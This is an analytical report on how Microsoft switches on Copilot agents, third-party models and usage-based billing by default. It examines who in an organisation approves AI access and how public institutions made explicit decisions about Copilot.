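Autopilot is an agent that works continuously for one person, even when that person is away. Microsoft previously called it Scout, and it grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’: Microsoft’s Copilot super app adds Autopilot*. In the same article, Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou says that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

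*Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that a private preview was due at the end of September. Microsoft began offering Autopilot to customers in Frontier at its Ignite conference on 17 November.

The user sets up Autopilot by giving it a name and a goal. Autopilot then examines the user's commitments, collaborators and working habits, proposes a plan and starts once the user approves it. It can then watch Teams channels, follow up on emails and run recurring tasks. In its Ignite announcement, Microsoft (2026) gave the example of a supplier review in which Autopilot builds the schedule, handles the meetings and contacts people for updates. Plugins can also connect Autopilot to other agents.

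Each Autopilot has its own agent identity and a named manager. The logs therefore show whether Tom or his Autopilot sent an email, and administrators can block the agent without locking Tom out.

Microsoft's demonstrations kept a person involved. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes one Autopilot, called Sebastian, that prepared 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them for its user to edit. Another built an expense report from receipts in an inbox, entered the items in a web form and checked with the user before submitting it.

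Microsoft says Autopilot "can check with you before key actions", but an administrator can decide whether its actions are approved automatically, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026). This resembles the choice between ServiceNow's supervised and autonomous modes. With automatic approval, a misunderstanding about a supplier could continue through several emails and a meeting before anyone noticed.

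There is also a new risk to the user's privacy. Colleagues can mention Tom's Autopilot in Teams and ask it for something. It has access to his priorities and current work, and may tell a colleague something Tom would have kept to himself.

The normal Copilot licence does not include Autopilot, so companies have to set up usage-based billing and grant employees access before they can use it. Millward reports that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing for eligible services by default from 2 November for Copilot licences aimed at small and midsize businesses. If Autopilot is one of those services, these businesses will not have to turn on billing themselves before their agents can act.

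### The vendors' case for agents that act

The basic argument for letting assistants act is that drafts and recommendations leave people too much work. An employee who asks an assistant to reorganise her week gets a list of suggestions and still has to move twelve meetings herself. Microsoft says Cowork "returns a completed result, not just a draft or a recommendation".

Microsoft also argues that companies are safer with agents built for business use. Claude Cowork runs on the user's device, whereas Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud. "We actually don't work locally, and that's a feature, not a bug," Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for workplace AI, told Fortune (2026). He said that the local approach raised security concerns when a company used it widely. Quickenden similarly favors Autopilot over OpenClaw because Microsoft designed Autopilot around a company's existing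 accounts, permissions and controls. This argument is good if employees would otherwise install such agents themselves, but weaker if they would not otherwise use agents that can take actions.

The evidence of benefits comes mostly from Microsoft and its customers. When Cowork went on sale, Microsoft described a team that used it to compare nearly 4,000 files, which would otherwise have taken weeks, and a sales manager who used it to review stalled deals in a morning instead of a week. These could be large savings, but both tasks are mainly reading. A third example, in which Cowork edits spreadsheets and updates flow charts after every change, is better evidence for letting an agent act, but Microsoft gave no figure for the time saved.

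Many large companies have at least tried Cowork. In June, Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500 used it, and by November the share was nearly 80%. At the drug company Lilly, more than 5,000 people use it every month. Microsoft also reports in its customer stories that Copilot users at the machinery maker JCB save about six hours a month. That figure covers Copilot as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved comes from acting.

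Microsoft has published more precise figures on cost. In June 2026, its staff ran 12 prompts a total of 125 times in Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork, using the same Anthropic model in both. Copilot Cowork was 30 to 40% cheaper per prompt on average. Microsoft took its own costs from internal logs and calculated those of Claude Cowork from public prices. In November it cited a report by the research firm GigaOm, which found that Copilot was 84% cheaper than Claude for an everyday user and 68% cheaper for an advanced one, at comparable quality. These comparisons can help a company choose between two acting agents, but they don't include an assistant that only drafts.

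TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) mentions recent reports of companies that did not get the return they expected from agents. At Ignite, Microsoft introduced a tool meant to help by estimating the value of agents' work. The estimate is based on how long a task typically takes a person and what share of it Cowork performed. If a report normally takes four hours and Cowork does three-quarters of it, the tool would presumably credit Cowork with three hours. Microsoft's description does not mention subtracting the time an employee spends checking or correcting the report.

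For agents that act, the harm from mistakes matters as much as the time saved. Microsoft's published results for Cowork don't include how often users cancelled an action it proposed or had to undo one they had approved.

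## Which AI features were switched on unless someone switched them off?

In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft moved several AI features from opt-in (off until an administrator switches them on) to default-on (active for a tenant unless an administrator switches them off). Its changes are easier to trace than its competitors' because it posts dated notices in its Message Center, a notice board for administrators, and several websites keep copies.

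A default can settle four different matters:

- availability: whether employees can use a feature at all
- data reach: what the feature can read, such as company files, the public web or an employee's screen
- power to act: what it can change, such as the pages of a SharePoint site
- model: which language model produces the answers, and on whose computers it runs

If an unwanted AI feature is available by default, Tom may have a button he never presses, but if the feature can also make changes by default, he could rearrange a shared site with one badly worded request.

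| Date | What became active by default | Kind of default | Notice | How to opt out | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place by April 2026 | Agents in tenants with Copilot licences | Availability | Unclear | Restrict or disable agents | Agents published company-wide need approval |
| 15 December 2025 | Researcher and Analyst, even where agents are disabled | Availability | 33 days | Block each one separately | None stated |
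| 7 January 2026 | Anthropic's models in Copilot | Model | 30 days | Disable Anthropic | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK, absent from government clouds |
| In place by April 2026 | Edit with Copilot, which changes Office documents | Power to act | Unclear | User access settings | Only web data for users without a licence |
| 4 May 2026 | Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint | Model | Unclear | A separate setting | Only for the EU, EFTA and UK |
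| Planned from mid-June 2026 | Copilot in SharePoint on all sites | Power to act | Unclear | Choose no sites, or exclude some | None stated |
| 22 July 2026 | Admin agent for administrators | Power to act | Already available when announced | Block or restrict it | None stated |
| 24 July 2026 | OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own computers | Model | 15 days | Choose "No users" | Absent from government clouds |
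| Due 9 December 2026 | Anthropic's models in the EU, EFTA and UK | Model | About four weeks | Choose "No users" | Models that need data retention stay off |
| Planned for January to March 2027 | Usage-based billing for small businesses | Availability of paid features | Over three months | Set the spending limit to zero | Only new licences bought through partners |

Four of the ten changes concern the model. Three let Copilot change something, but only at a user's request and within that user's permissions. Microsoft kept Cowork and Autopilot opt-in; both can work for longer without supervision.

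### Agents, Researcher and Analyst

Microsoft enables agents by default in every tenant with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences. In April 2026 the default gave all users access, according to *Copilot Admin Toggles*, a guide to Copilot's settings for financial firms. An administrator must still approve an agent before an employee can publish it to the whole company.

Less is switched on by default for companies that have only Copilot Chat, the basic version included with ordinary Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Agents that answer from written instructions and public websites are on and cost nothing extra, according to *Microsoft 365 Agent Store*, a guide by the IT services firm Penta. Agents that reach shared company data are off, and companies pay to use them.

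Researcher, which writes long reports, and Analyst, which works through data, used to follow an organisation's general setting for agents. From 15 December 2025, employees with Copilot licences could open both through the tools menu in Copilot Chat, even if their organisation had set agents to "No users". That setting hid the two tools only from the navigation bar and from the list of agents that users can mention. To remove them completely, the organisation had to block each one in its inventory of agents.

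Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) called Researcher and Analyst part of Copilot's core experience and said the change reflected customer feedback. This makes some sense, since both are closer to Copilot's own search and writing than to an outside developer's agent. But the change also reduced what the bank's explicit choice covered.

### The companies that run Copilot's models

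Suppose Tom asks Copilot to summarise a supplier's contract. The contract's text stays with Microsoft if Microsoft runs the language model that writes the summary, but it goes to another company's computers, possibly in another country, if Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model. Tom gets a summary either way, but his employer may have promised the supplier that its data would stay in Europe.

Customers who wanted Anthropic's Claude models at first had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own contract terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which placed the models under Microsoft's contracts and oversight. On 8 December 2025 a setting for the models appeared in the admin center, on by default for most commercial customers, and it took effect on 7 January 2026. A global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant, could switch the models off.

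Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, warned that having Claude on by default could cause problems for customers with rules about where their data may go. Anthropic processed the data mainly in the United States, mostly in Amazon's and Google's data centres. The firm added that customers could disable Claude without losing functionality, because it was optional and did not affect Copilot's default OpenAI model.

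That became less true during 2026. Microsoft lists Cowork, which uses Anthropic's models, among the products that depend on an outside AI provider. Users also choose the model less often. Millward reported that by October, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task. If that mode can pick Claude, a company that leaves Anthropic enabled may send data to Anthropic without any employee asking for Claude.

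Copilot had used OpenAI's models for years, but Microsoft ran them on its own Azure cloud service. The July change added a setting that also allowed OpenAI to run them, starting with GPT-5.6. Microsoft said in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), published on 9 July, that the setting was off and would switch on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator made a choice. Berry (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, later confirmed that Microsoft had enabled the models for eligible commercial customers.

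Microsoft's reason was that customers would get new models sooner. Microsoft said in the same notice that GPT-5.6 would also be available on Azure, though perhaps not in every part of Copilot. An administrator who chose "No users" would therefore not lose GPT-5.6 altogether, so a cautious company would give up fairly little by opting out.

The contract is similar in both cases, but the protections differ. According to Topedia Blog's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio*, Microsoft's commitment to process European data in Europe covers the OpenAI-run models, with some exceptions, but its promises to process data within a particular country do not. ChangePilot, a service that tracks Microsoft's changes, lists two security and control certifications, SOC 1 Type 2 and HITRUST, that cover the Azure version but not the OpenAI-run one. A hospital that relies on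 HITRUST, which is common in American healthcare, would have had 15 days to notice that it was missing.

So far, Microsoft has largely limited default-on access to models covered by its own contractual protections. xAI's models were off by default in April 2026, and xAI's own terms governed their use. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also stay off everywhere until an administrator opts in, because Anthropic stores data from these models, mostly for up to 30 days. This approach keeps customers from unexpectedly coming under another company's terms, but their data may still be processed in a location they didn't expect.

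### How Europe's exception shrank

In January 2026 Microsoft left Anthropic's Claude models off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway and Switzerland. The models fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Customers in these regions who had opted in under Anthropic's old terms had to opt in again. Government clouds did not get the models because they lacked FedRAMP, the US government's security certification for cloud services.

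In the first change, Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in Office programs and turned it on by default for European tenants from 4 May, according to the copy of the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. A German company that had left the main Anthropic setting off also had to switch off the new one, or Copilot in Excel could still send data to Claude outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft said that it encrypted the data in transit and would not store customer data outside the boundary.

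Microsoft's accounts of the May change are hard to combine. In its documentation, Microsoft says the setting is on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026 and tells older tenants to check their own notices. In another notice, about editing Word documents, Microsoft said Claude would be off by default in Europe. A European administrator could therefore have found different defaults for Word and Excel in the same subscription.

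On 5 November, Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot and agents, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Microsoft would move Claude's processing into the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna wrote that the setting was off by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could enable it, so an administrator who read only this post would have had no reason to act.

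Microsoft's plan to change the default became public within days. On 9 December, it is due to enable Claude for all users in tenants that have never made a choice, and leave it off where an administrator has explicitly disabled it (Topedia Blog, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). Microsoft is also retiring the option that allowed Claude only in Office programs. Tenants with that option, including any that deliberately picked it as a compromise, will move to "All users" unless they choose something else first (erik365.blog, *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026*, 2026).

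For EU customers, the move eliminates the main reason for the exception. Microsoft promised to complete the move by the end of 2026, but the default changes on 9 December. If the move takes longer than planned, some newly enabled tenants could briefly have data processed outside the boundary.

Claude will be on by default for British Copilot customers from 9 December, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Anthropic will still process these customers' data in the United States. A British company that was content to leave Claude off in January therefore has the same reason to object in December, but it now has to switch Claude off itself.

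### What Copilot may read and change

Several default settings give Copilot access to more information. The guide for financial firms lists web search as on by default and recommends that these firms turn it off. Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Change Digest* (2026) describes another, which lets users share their screen or camera with Copilot during a voice conversation. The rollout was due to finish in late July 2026. Users have to start the sharing themselves, but they may have a customer's medical record open in another window when they do.

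In May 2024, customers of Salesforce's Slack objected that it used their data by default to train machine-learning models for features such as channel recommendations, and that a company had to email Slack to opt out. Slack said it did not use this data to train generative models, the kind that write text. Opting out by email is clumsier than using a switch in the settings, and the administrator has to wait for an answer.

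Fewer of the features switched on by default give AI more power to act. Copilot in SharePoint is the clearest example. An employee with editing rights can ask it to reorganise a document library, build a site, or create and update pages. It was off by default, but Microsoft planned to make it available by default on all sites from mid-June 2026, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*. Administrators could exclude chosen sites or keep the feature off everywhere, and Microsoft said it would respect existing opt-outs.

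Copilot in SharePoint works within Tom's own permissions, but these may include editing rights left over from his old department. With one request, he can have Copilot move 300 documents in the wrong library into new folders, which he would otherwise have to do himself.

Edit with Copilot is on by default for everyone, including employees without a Copilot licence, but the employee usually has the document open and can see what changes. ServiceNow's software groups agents by default into teams that can call on one another, which affects how far an action can spread.

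Microsoft doesn't switch on every AI feature by default. The April guide listed the Cowork preview as on for licensed users, but from the general release in June an administrator had to activate usage-based billing to unlock Cowork, according to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*. Employees who had used the preview lost access from 1 July if their company had not activated this billing, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice on PupuWeb.

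### Default-on billing

Billing can work as a safeguard, because somebody has to agree to pay before employees can use a feature. Microsoft plans to remove that step for some small businesses. In September 2026 it announced usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, the version of Copilot for small and midsize companies. DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026) reproduces the notice.

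Microsoft has twice delayed default usage-based billing for Copilot, from 2 November to 1 December and then to some time between January and March 2027, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*. The change will apply only to new licences that companies buy through Microsoft's partners, the firms that resell and manage its software. Microsoft promised these partners at least 30 days to test the billing before it starts.

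Each user will have a default limit of 4,000 credits a month, worth about $40. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Spending Policies*, calculated that a company with 100 users could spend $4,000 a month without anyone explicitly approving it. For a company with the maximum of 300 seats, the ceiling would be $12,000 a month. A company whose employees never open a metered feature would pay nothing extra. Partners can set the limit to zero.

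Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that usage-based billing ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". That is a better argument for metering than for switching it on without asking, because a company can only judge the value of an agent's work if it knows it is paying for it. The delays suggest that objections to a default can work when they come from the firms that sell the product.

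The planned defaults could also combine. In the summer of 2026, a small business in France that wanted Cowork had to enable Anthropic, set up billing and switch on Cowork. If Microsoft carries out both plans, a French business that buys Copilot Business through a partner in spring 2027 will start with Anthropic enabled and billing set up. Neither default lets an agent act, but the business will only have to switch on Cowork to have an agent that can send email.

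### When AI comes with the subscription

On 15 January 2025, Google began bundling its Gemini AI features into the business and enterprise plans of Workspace, its rival to Microsoft 365. Before that, the Business Standard plan cost $12 per user per month, plus $20 for each user who had Gemini. Google replaced this with a single price of $14 that included the AI features.

For a company with 100 employees, the monthly bill fell from $3,200 to $1,400 if everyone had already been using Gemini, and rose from $1,200 to $1,400 if nobody had. It stayed the same if ten employees had been using it. Google presented the change as a way to give every employee AI at an affordable price. Administrators could restrict the features, but this did not bring back the old price.

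Slack also added more AI to its paid plans in June 2025 and raised the price of its Business+ plan from $12.50 to $15 per user per month. Atlassian, which makes Jira, began including its Rovo AI search and agents in subscriptions in April 2025.

Bundling AI into a subscription gives administrators a reason to leave it on. When AI was a separate purchase, someone had to argue for it and someone else had to approve the cost. Once it is bundled, the company pays for it whether or not employees use it, and an administrator who switches it off has to justify not using something the company has paid for.

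The vendor can also change what the bundle contains. In November 2026 Microsoft began limiting the use of some Copilot Chat features for employees without a Copilot licence, although Chat remains part of their subscriptions. Administrators can't see or adjust the limits, according to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026).

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over the addition of Copilot to its Personal and Family plans, which are consumer subscriptions. The annual price of a Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the increase or cancel, when they could also have switched to a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to customers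 who switched.

### Does silence count as a decision?

Vendors have a reasonable case for turning features on by default. Many small companies have no one who follows new AI products, so an opt-in feature might stay off for years even if employees would benefit from it. Turning it on by default saves these companies work. Large companies with strict rules usually have administrators who can turn it off in a few minutes, provided they learn about it in time.

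Critics doubt that last condition. Empowering.Cloud warned that employees would share their screens with Copilot "without that decision ever having been deliberately made". Penta made the same complaint about agents and billing. Both companies sell help with Microsoft's settings, so they gain from customers' worries, but the dates in Microsoft's notices support them. The OpenAI change came in July with fifteen days' notice, which is shorter than many employees' summer holidays. Customers may also fail to read the notices or act on them.

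Microsoft also can't tell whether an administrator left a setting unchanged on purpose. A European administrator may have checked the Anthropic setting in January, seen that it was off and left it that way. On 9 December, Microsoft is due to treat that administrator as having made no choice, the same as one who never opened the page.

To get around this in SharePoint, Tobias Asböck, the system engineer who writes Topedia Blog, recommends that administrators who want Copilot off run the command that sets it to "NoSites", even if that is already the value, and check the setting after the rollout begins. "I would also not trust the Microsoft rollout," he writes. Microsoft could remove the extra work by adding a button to confirm the current setting, which would let administrators record "off" as a decision.

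## Who approved the access?

Microsoft can set a default without asking the customer, but several people can still allow or block an agent's access. Suppose Maria, the finance manager, builds an agent that answers questions about supplier contracts and shares it with Tom in sales. The agent uses Tom's permissions to search a SharePoint site, which he can open because a colleague once shared it with all staff. When Tom asks what discount a supplier gives the company, the agent tells him.

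### Everyone who could have said no

| Who | What they see | What they can refuse | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | How customers in general use its products | To switch agents on by default | Agents stay off until a customer enables them |
| Executive who signs the licence | The price, the contract and a description of the product | The purchase | The company has no Copilot |
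| Administrator | Microsoft's notices and a list of agents | A feature, a type of agent or Maria's agent alone | Agents stay on for everyone |
| Security officer | Logs and reports on risky sharing | Often nothing directly, but can ask the administrator to block the agent | The agent keeps running |
| Data protection officer | A written account of how the company uses personal data | Nothing directly, but can advise against the deployment | The agent keeps running |
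| Maria, the maker | The sites and tools she gives the agent | To add a site or share the agent | There is no agent |
| Tom, the employee | The agent's name and description, and sometimes a consent screen | To use the agent | He gets no answer |

The executive, Maria and Tom each want something from the agent and have to act to get it. The administrator and the two officers are supposed to limit the risk, but that also requires them to act. If all three are busy that month, the agent stays available.

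The executive's signature is the most formal approval, but Copilot can do much more now than when the first customers signed in 2023.

The administrator knows more about individual agents. Microsoft says the admin center lists each agent's capabilities, data sources and custom actions. It would show that Maria's agent reads a certain finance site, but not that the site contains discounts the sales department isn't supposed to know about. An administrator in the IT department may not know that either.

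Microsoft requires a more senior administrator, either a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, to approve application permissions. These permissions let an agent work without a signed-in user, sometimes across a whole tenant. For other agents, Microsoft (2025) announced in September that an AI administrator, a narrower role, could deploy an agent once a Global Administrator had consented to its permissions. In the same notice, Microsoft promised some automation for low-risk agents.

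ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* describes a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders, 93% of whom were confident that their governance of Microsoft 365 could support AI responsibly. But only 51% of the organisations had completed an organisation-wide review since enabling Microsoft's AI tools. ShareGate sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap.

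Many European organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on personal data but doesn't make the final decision. The main document is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which describes how an organisation will use personal data, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. Microsoft publishes DPIA templates for Copilot that customers can adapt. These save work, but they also mean that the company selling the product writes the first draft of the customer's risk assessment.

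Maria chooses what her agent reads and whom she shares it with. An administrator can restrict sharing of agents built with Agent Builder, the simple tool inside Copilot, but Microsoft says even the strictest setting, "No users", lets makers share directly with specific people. Maria can therefore share the agent with Tom without asking anyone.

Tom makes the last decision with the least information. If an agent connects to an outside service, he may see a screen that lists the requested permissions. He can accept or cancel, but he has a customer waiting, and the screen doesn't show whether the company meant him to read those contracts.

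### How a notice becomes an approval

Customers don't have to confirm that they have read a Message Center notice or that they agree with it. Microsoft makes the change unless an administrator opts out by the date in the notice.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows this procedure for new subprocessors. A customer can authorise future subprocessors in general terms, as long as the vendor announces each new one and the customer can object. The executive gives this general authorisation by signing the contract, and the customer then approves each new subprocessor by not objecting. Lugo (2026), a consultant, writes in *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* that Microsoft's terms typically allow 30 days for objections, after which the customer has accepted the change by default. The customer still has to update its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Lugo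 estimates takes between half a day and a day.

The right to object is useful only if the notice reaches someone who can use it. Message Center notices go to administrators, but a promise to keep a supplier's data in Europe may be in a contract that only the legal department has read. Microsoft can't know about that promise, and its notices don't help the administrator much. Several say under "Compliance considerations" that Microsoft has identified none and that customers should review the change as appropriate.

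Cloud software needs some procedure like this. Microsoft couldn't fix a security flaw if it had to wait for every customer to approve the fix, and few administrators want to approve a new icon. But large changes arrive in the same way as small ones. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new name, icon and web address for the Copilot app. In the same notice, it explained to administrators how to limit personal accounts in the app, which matters far more to a bank than the icon.

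### Two procedures that ask first

Employees can request access to an agent that their company's settings block, but only if Microsoft made the agent. They send the request from the Agent Store, and an administrator approves or rejects it for that one person. Microsoft marked the feature as launched on 10 July 2026.

The request procedure produces a real approval, because a named person asks and another answers. It also helps Microsoft sell its agents. If a company disallows Microsoft's agents, employees can't install them but still see them in the store, while disallowed agents from other developers disappear. Employees may then request Microsoft's blocked agents and put pressure on the administrator. The procedure was on by default, according to Microsoft (2026).

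The second procedure applies to agents that employees build. If Maria wants the whole company to find her contracts agent in the store, she has to submit it for review:

1. Maria selects "Submit to your org catalog" and fills in the required information.
2. An administrator opens the list of requests, examines the agent and its permissions, and publishes or rejects it.
3. If the administrator publishes it, they choose who can use it and whether to install it for them in advance. They can also apply a security template.
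4. Microsoft's system makes a copy of the agent for the store, and the administrator controls that copy.
5. If Maria changes her agent, colleagues who use the store's version get the change only after another review.

The copy stops Maria from adding the payroll site for everyone after she gets approval for an agent that reads one harmless site. But her original agent still exists, and she can keep sharing it with individual colleagues.

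Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) reports that administrators don't receive a notification when someone submits an agent, and advises companies to set up a separate channel for notifying them. Unanswered requests evidently piled up. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that from 20 August it would permanently delete requests made before 1 June that were still pending (*One-time cleanup of aged pending requests in All Agents*, 2026).

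An administrator who ignored both lists that summer would have accepted Microsoft's changes and turned down the employees' requests.

### Employees who bring their own Copilot

Sometimes the employee acts first and the company has to object. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that people would be able to use Copilot from one account on documents that belong to another, with the rollout due to begin in March. On 1 October, it promoted the feature alongside new consumer subscriptions, under the title *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*.

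Even if Tom's employer has decided that he doesn't need a Copilot licence, he can pay for a personal subscription, add that account to Word, open a company document with his work account and ask Copilot to summarise it. His personal account gives him the right to use Copilot, but his work account still determines which files he can open. The company's audit logging and data protection terms also apply, according to Microsoft's announcement (Baroudi, 2025).

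Unlike a colleague with a company licence, Tom can't search the company's email and files or ask about documents other than the open one. The limit is partial, because Microsoft also says he can generate drafts that refer to specific documents he has access to.

If administrators enabled the policy or never changed it, Copilot from outside accounts would work on company files. They could block this by disabling the policy for everyone or for chosen groups, starting about a month before the rollout. Government tenants never got the feature.

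Baroudi argued that employees were already using their own AI tools at work and that this one was safer than most. The argument is strong if Tom would otherwise paste the contract into a free chatbot. Some administrators who commented on the post liked the idea, and one compared it to buying his own headset. Others objected that the choice should have been theirs. A commenter called TDobson had disabled the feature "almost immediately", partly because employees might feel pressure to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues. Microsoft replied that administrators could turn it off.

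The app with the new name and icon raised a related problem in August 2026, because employees can switch in it from a work account to a personal one, which gives them access to the consumer version of Copilot. To prevent that, Microsoft recommended Tenant Restrictions, a general control over which accounts people can log in to. Fowler (2026) tested this in *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access* and found it clumsy. The control blocks personal Microsoft accounts in general, so it can also keep an employee out of Hotmail, and administrators can't set it per user. It worked on Fowler's computer, but it produced repeated login prompts and vague errors instead of a message that the company had blocked the account. Fowler had first asked the Copilot in Microsoft's admin center how to block personal Copilot access, and it described a setting that doesn't exist.

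### Institutions that made an explicit decision

In March 2024 Catherine Szpindor, then Chief Administrative Officer of the US House of Representatives, told congressional offices that Microsoft's Copilot was "unauthorized for House use". The House's Office of Cybersecurity feared it would leak data to cloud services the House had not approved (Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024)). The ban covered the commercial version, and Szpindor's office said it would evaluate a government version later.

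The House reversed its ban on Copilot in September 2025. After technical staff had tested Copilot from June, the House offered up to 6,000 one-year licences for a version that can connect to email and OneDrive files, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). In June 2026 all House staff got access to a secure AI chatbot, which the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) does not name. The report also mentions training in Copilot, so the House had evidently not reinstated the ban. In July, Representative Stephanie Bice requested funding for an agent that would go further by connecting to data sources throughout the House, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026).

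Careful reviews are slow, and people find other tools while they wait. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked the House for $500,000 to speed up its procurement and security reviews, warning that it would otherwise "struggle to retain relevancy". In August, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted part of a chatbot's answer, including the time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Luna said that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and that she preferred Grok while her aide preferred Claude, which suggests personal taste more than the result of a review.

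Dutch universities and schools used a shared assessment of Copilot. SURF, their IT cooperative, found four high risks in December 2024 and advised members not to use Copilot for the time being. Privacy-Web reported that it was unclear what personal data Microsoft collected about Copilot's use, and that users were likely to trust Copilot's incorrect statements about people. Microsoft then made or promised changes. By September 2025, Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, counted two medium and nine low risks in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The medium risks concerned inaccurate personal data and Microsoft's retention of some usage data for 18 months.

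SURF's new advice was to exercise restraint. Institutions could consider limited use if they wrote clear policies, blocked access to Microsoft's Bing search engine and monitored the quality of Copilot's work. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that a reassessment in May 2026 left this advice unchanged, with both medium risks still in place. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, presents the result more positively, as confirmation that institutions can use Copilot responsibly.

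An explicit decision can take a lot of work. The Danish state's assessment, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long. Its first page names the agency responsible for the data, two contact people and the data protection officer, so anyone can later check who was responsible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined an earlier step, the contract. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365. Among other things, the Commission's contract did not sufficiently specify which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes (EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024)). The EDPS ordered the Commission to fix this and suspend certain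 transfers of data outside Europe by 9 December 2024.

The EDPS closed the case in July 2025. The Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2025), wrote in the closing letter that the Commission was "now in control of what happens" in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission had also taken measures to keep the purposes of data processing defined even if Microsoft changed how its services work. Customers who approve changes by silence lack this protection. However, EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) notes that the case covered only certain legal provisions, and the letter doesn't mention Copilot, so the closure is not an approval of Copilot.

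In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff. Some features sent data to cloud services, and the Parliament's IT support desk was still working out how much, according to POLITICO's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The Parliament would not say which features it had disabled, so it's unclear whether Copilot was among them.

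The Parliament then built its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, to give members approved access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral (Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). In July it was still testing the platform, with a wider release possible in September. About 2,100 people, a fifth of the Parliament's staff, already used AI tools daily, according to PCWPlus' *Saját AI-platformot kap az Európai Parlament*. By November the Parliament was preparing new rules on AI use, and its president, Roberta Metsola, had told members not to rely on AI when drafting laws (Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

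SURF and the Commission also got Microsoft to change its product or its contract by negotiating for many institutions at once. A company with 200 employees can only choose among the options Microsoft offers.

### How many companies have held back?

Companies also explicitly decide against Copilot, though they rarely publish these decisions. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (21 July 2026) reported that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security or infrastructure at organisations that use Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States.

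CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions and advertises it in the same press release. A company that postponed Copilot by two months to correct its permissions also counts toward the 66%, the same as one that gave up on it, so the figure is compatible with Copilot's strong sales.

Among top executives and vice presidents, 73% reported a delay or cancellation, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView attributes the difference to senior people seeing the risks most clearly. They also have the authority to stop a rollout, and may know about more delays.

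Another 73% figure in the release is easy to confuse with this one. CoreView gives it as the share of organisations concerned that AI is already revealing sensitive information internally. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes it as the share of delaying organisations that gave this concern as their reason.

The survey found that 63% of organisations postpone or limit their reviews of who has access to what because the reviews take too long. Many companies that paused Copilot may therefore have been waiting for a clean-up that nobody had time to do.

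### Did nobody decide, or did many people decide a little?

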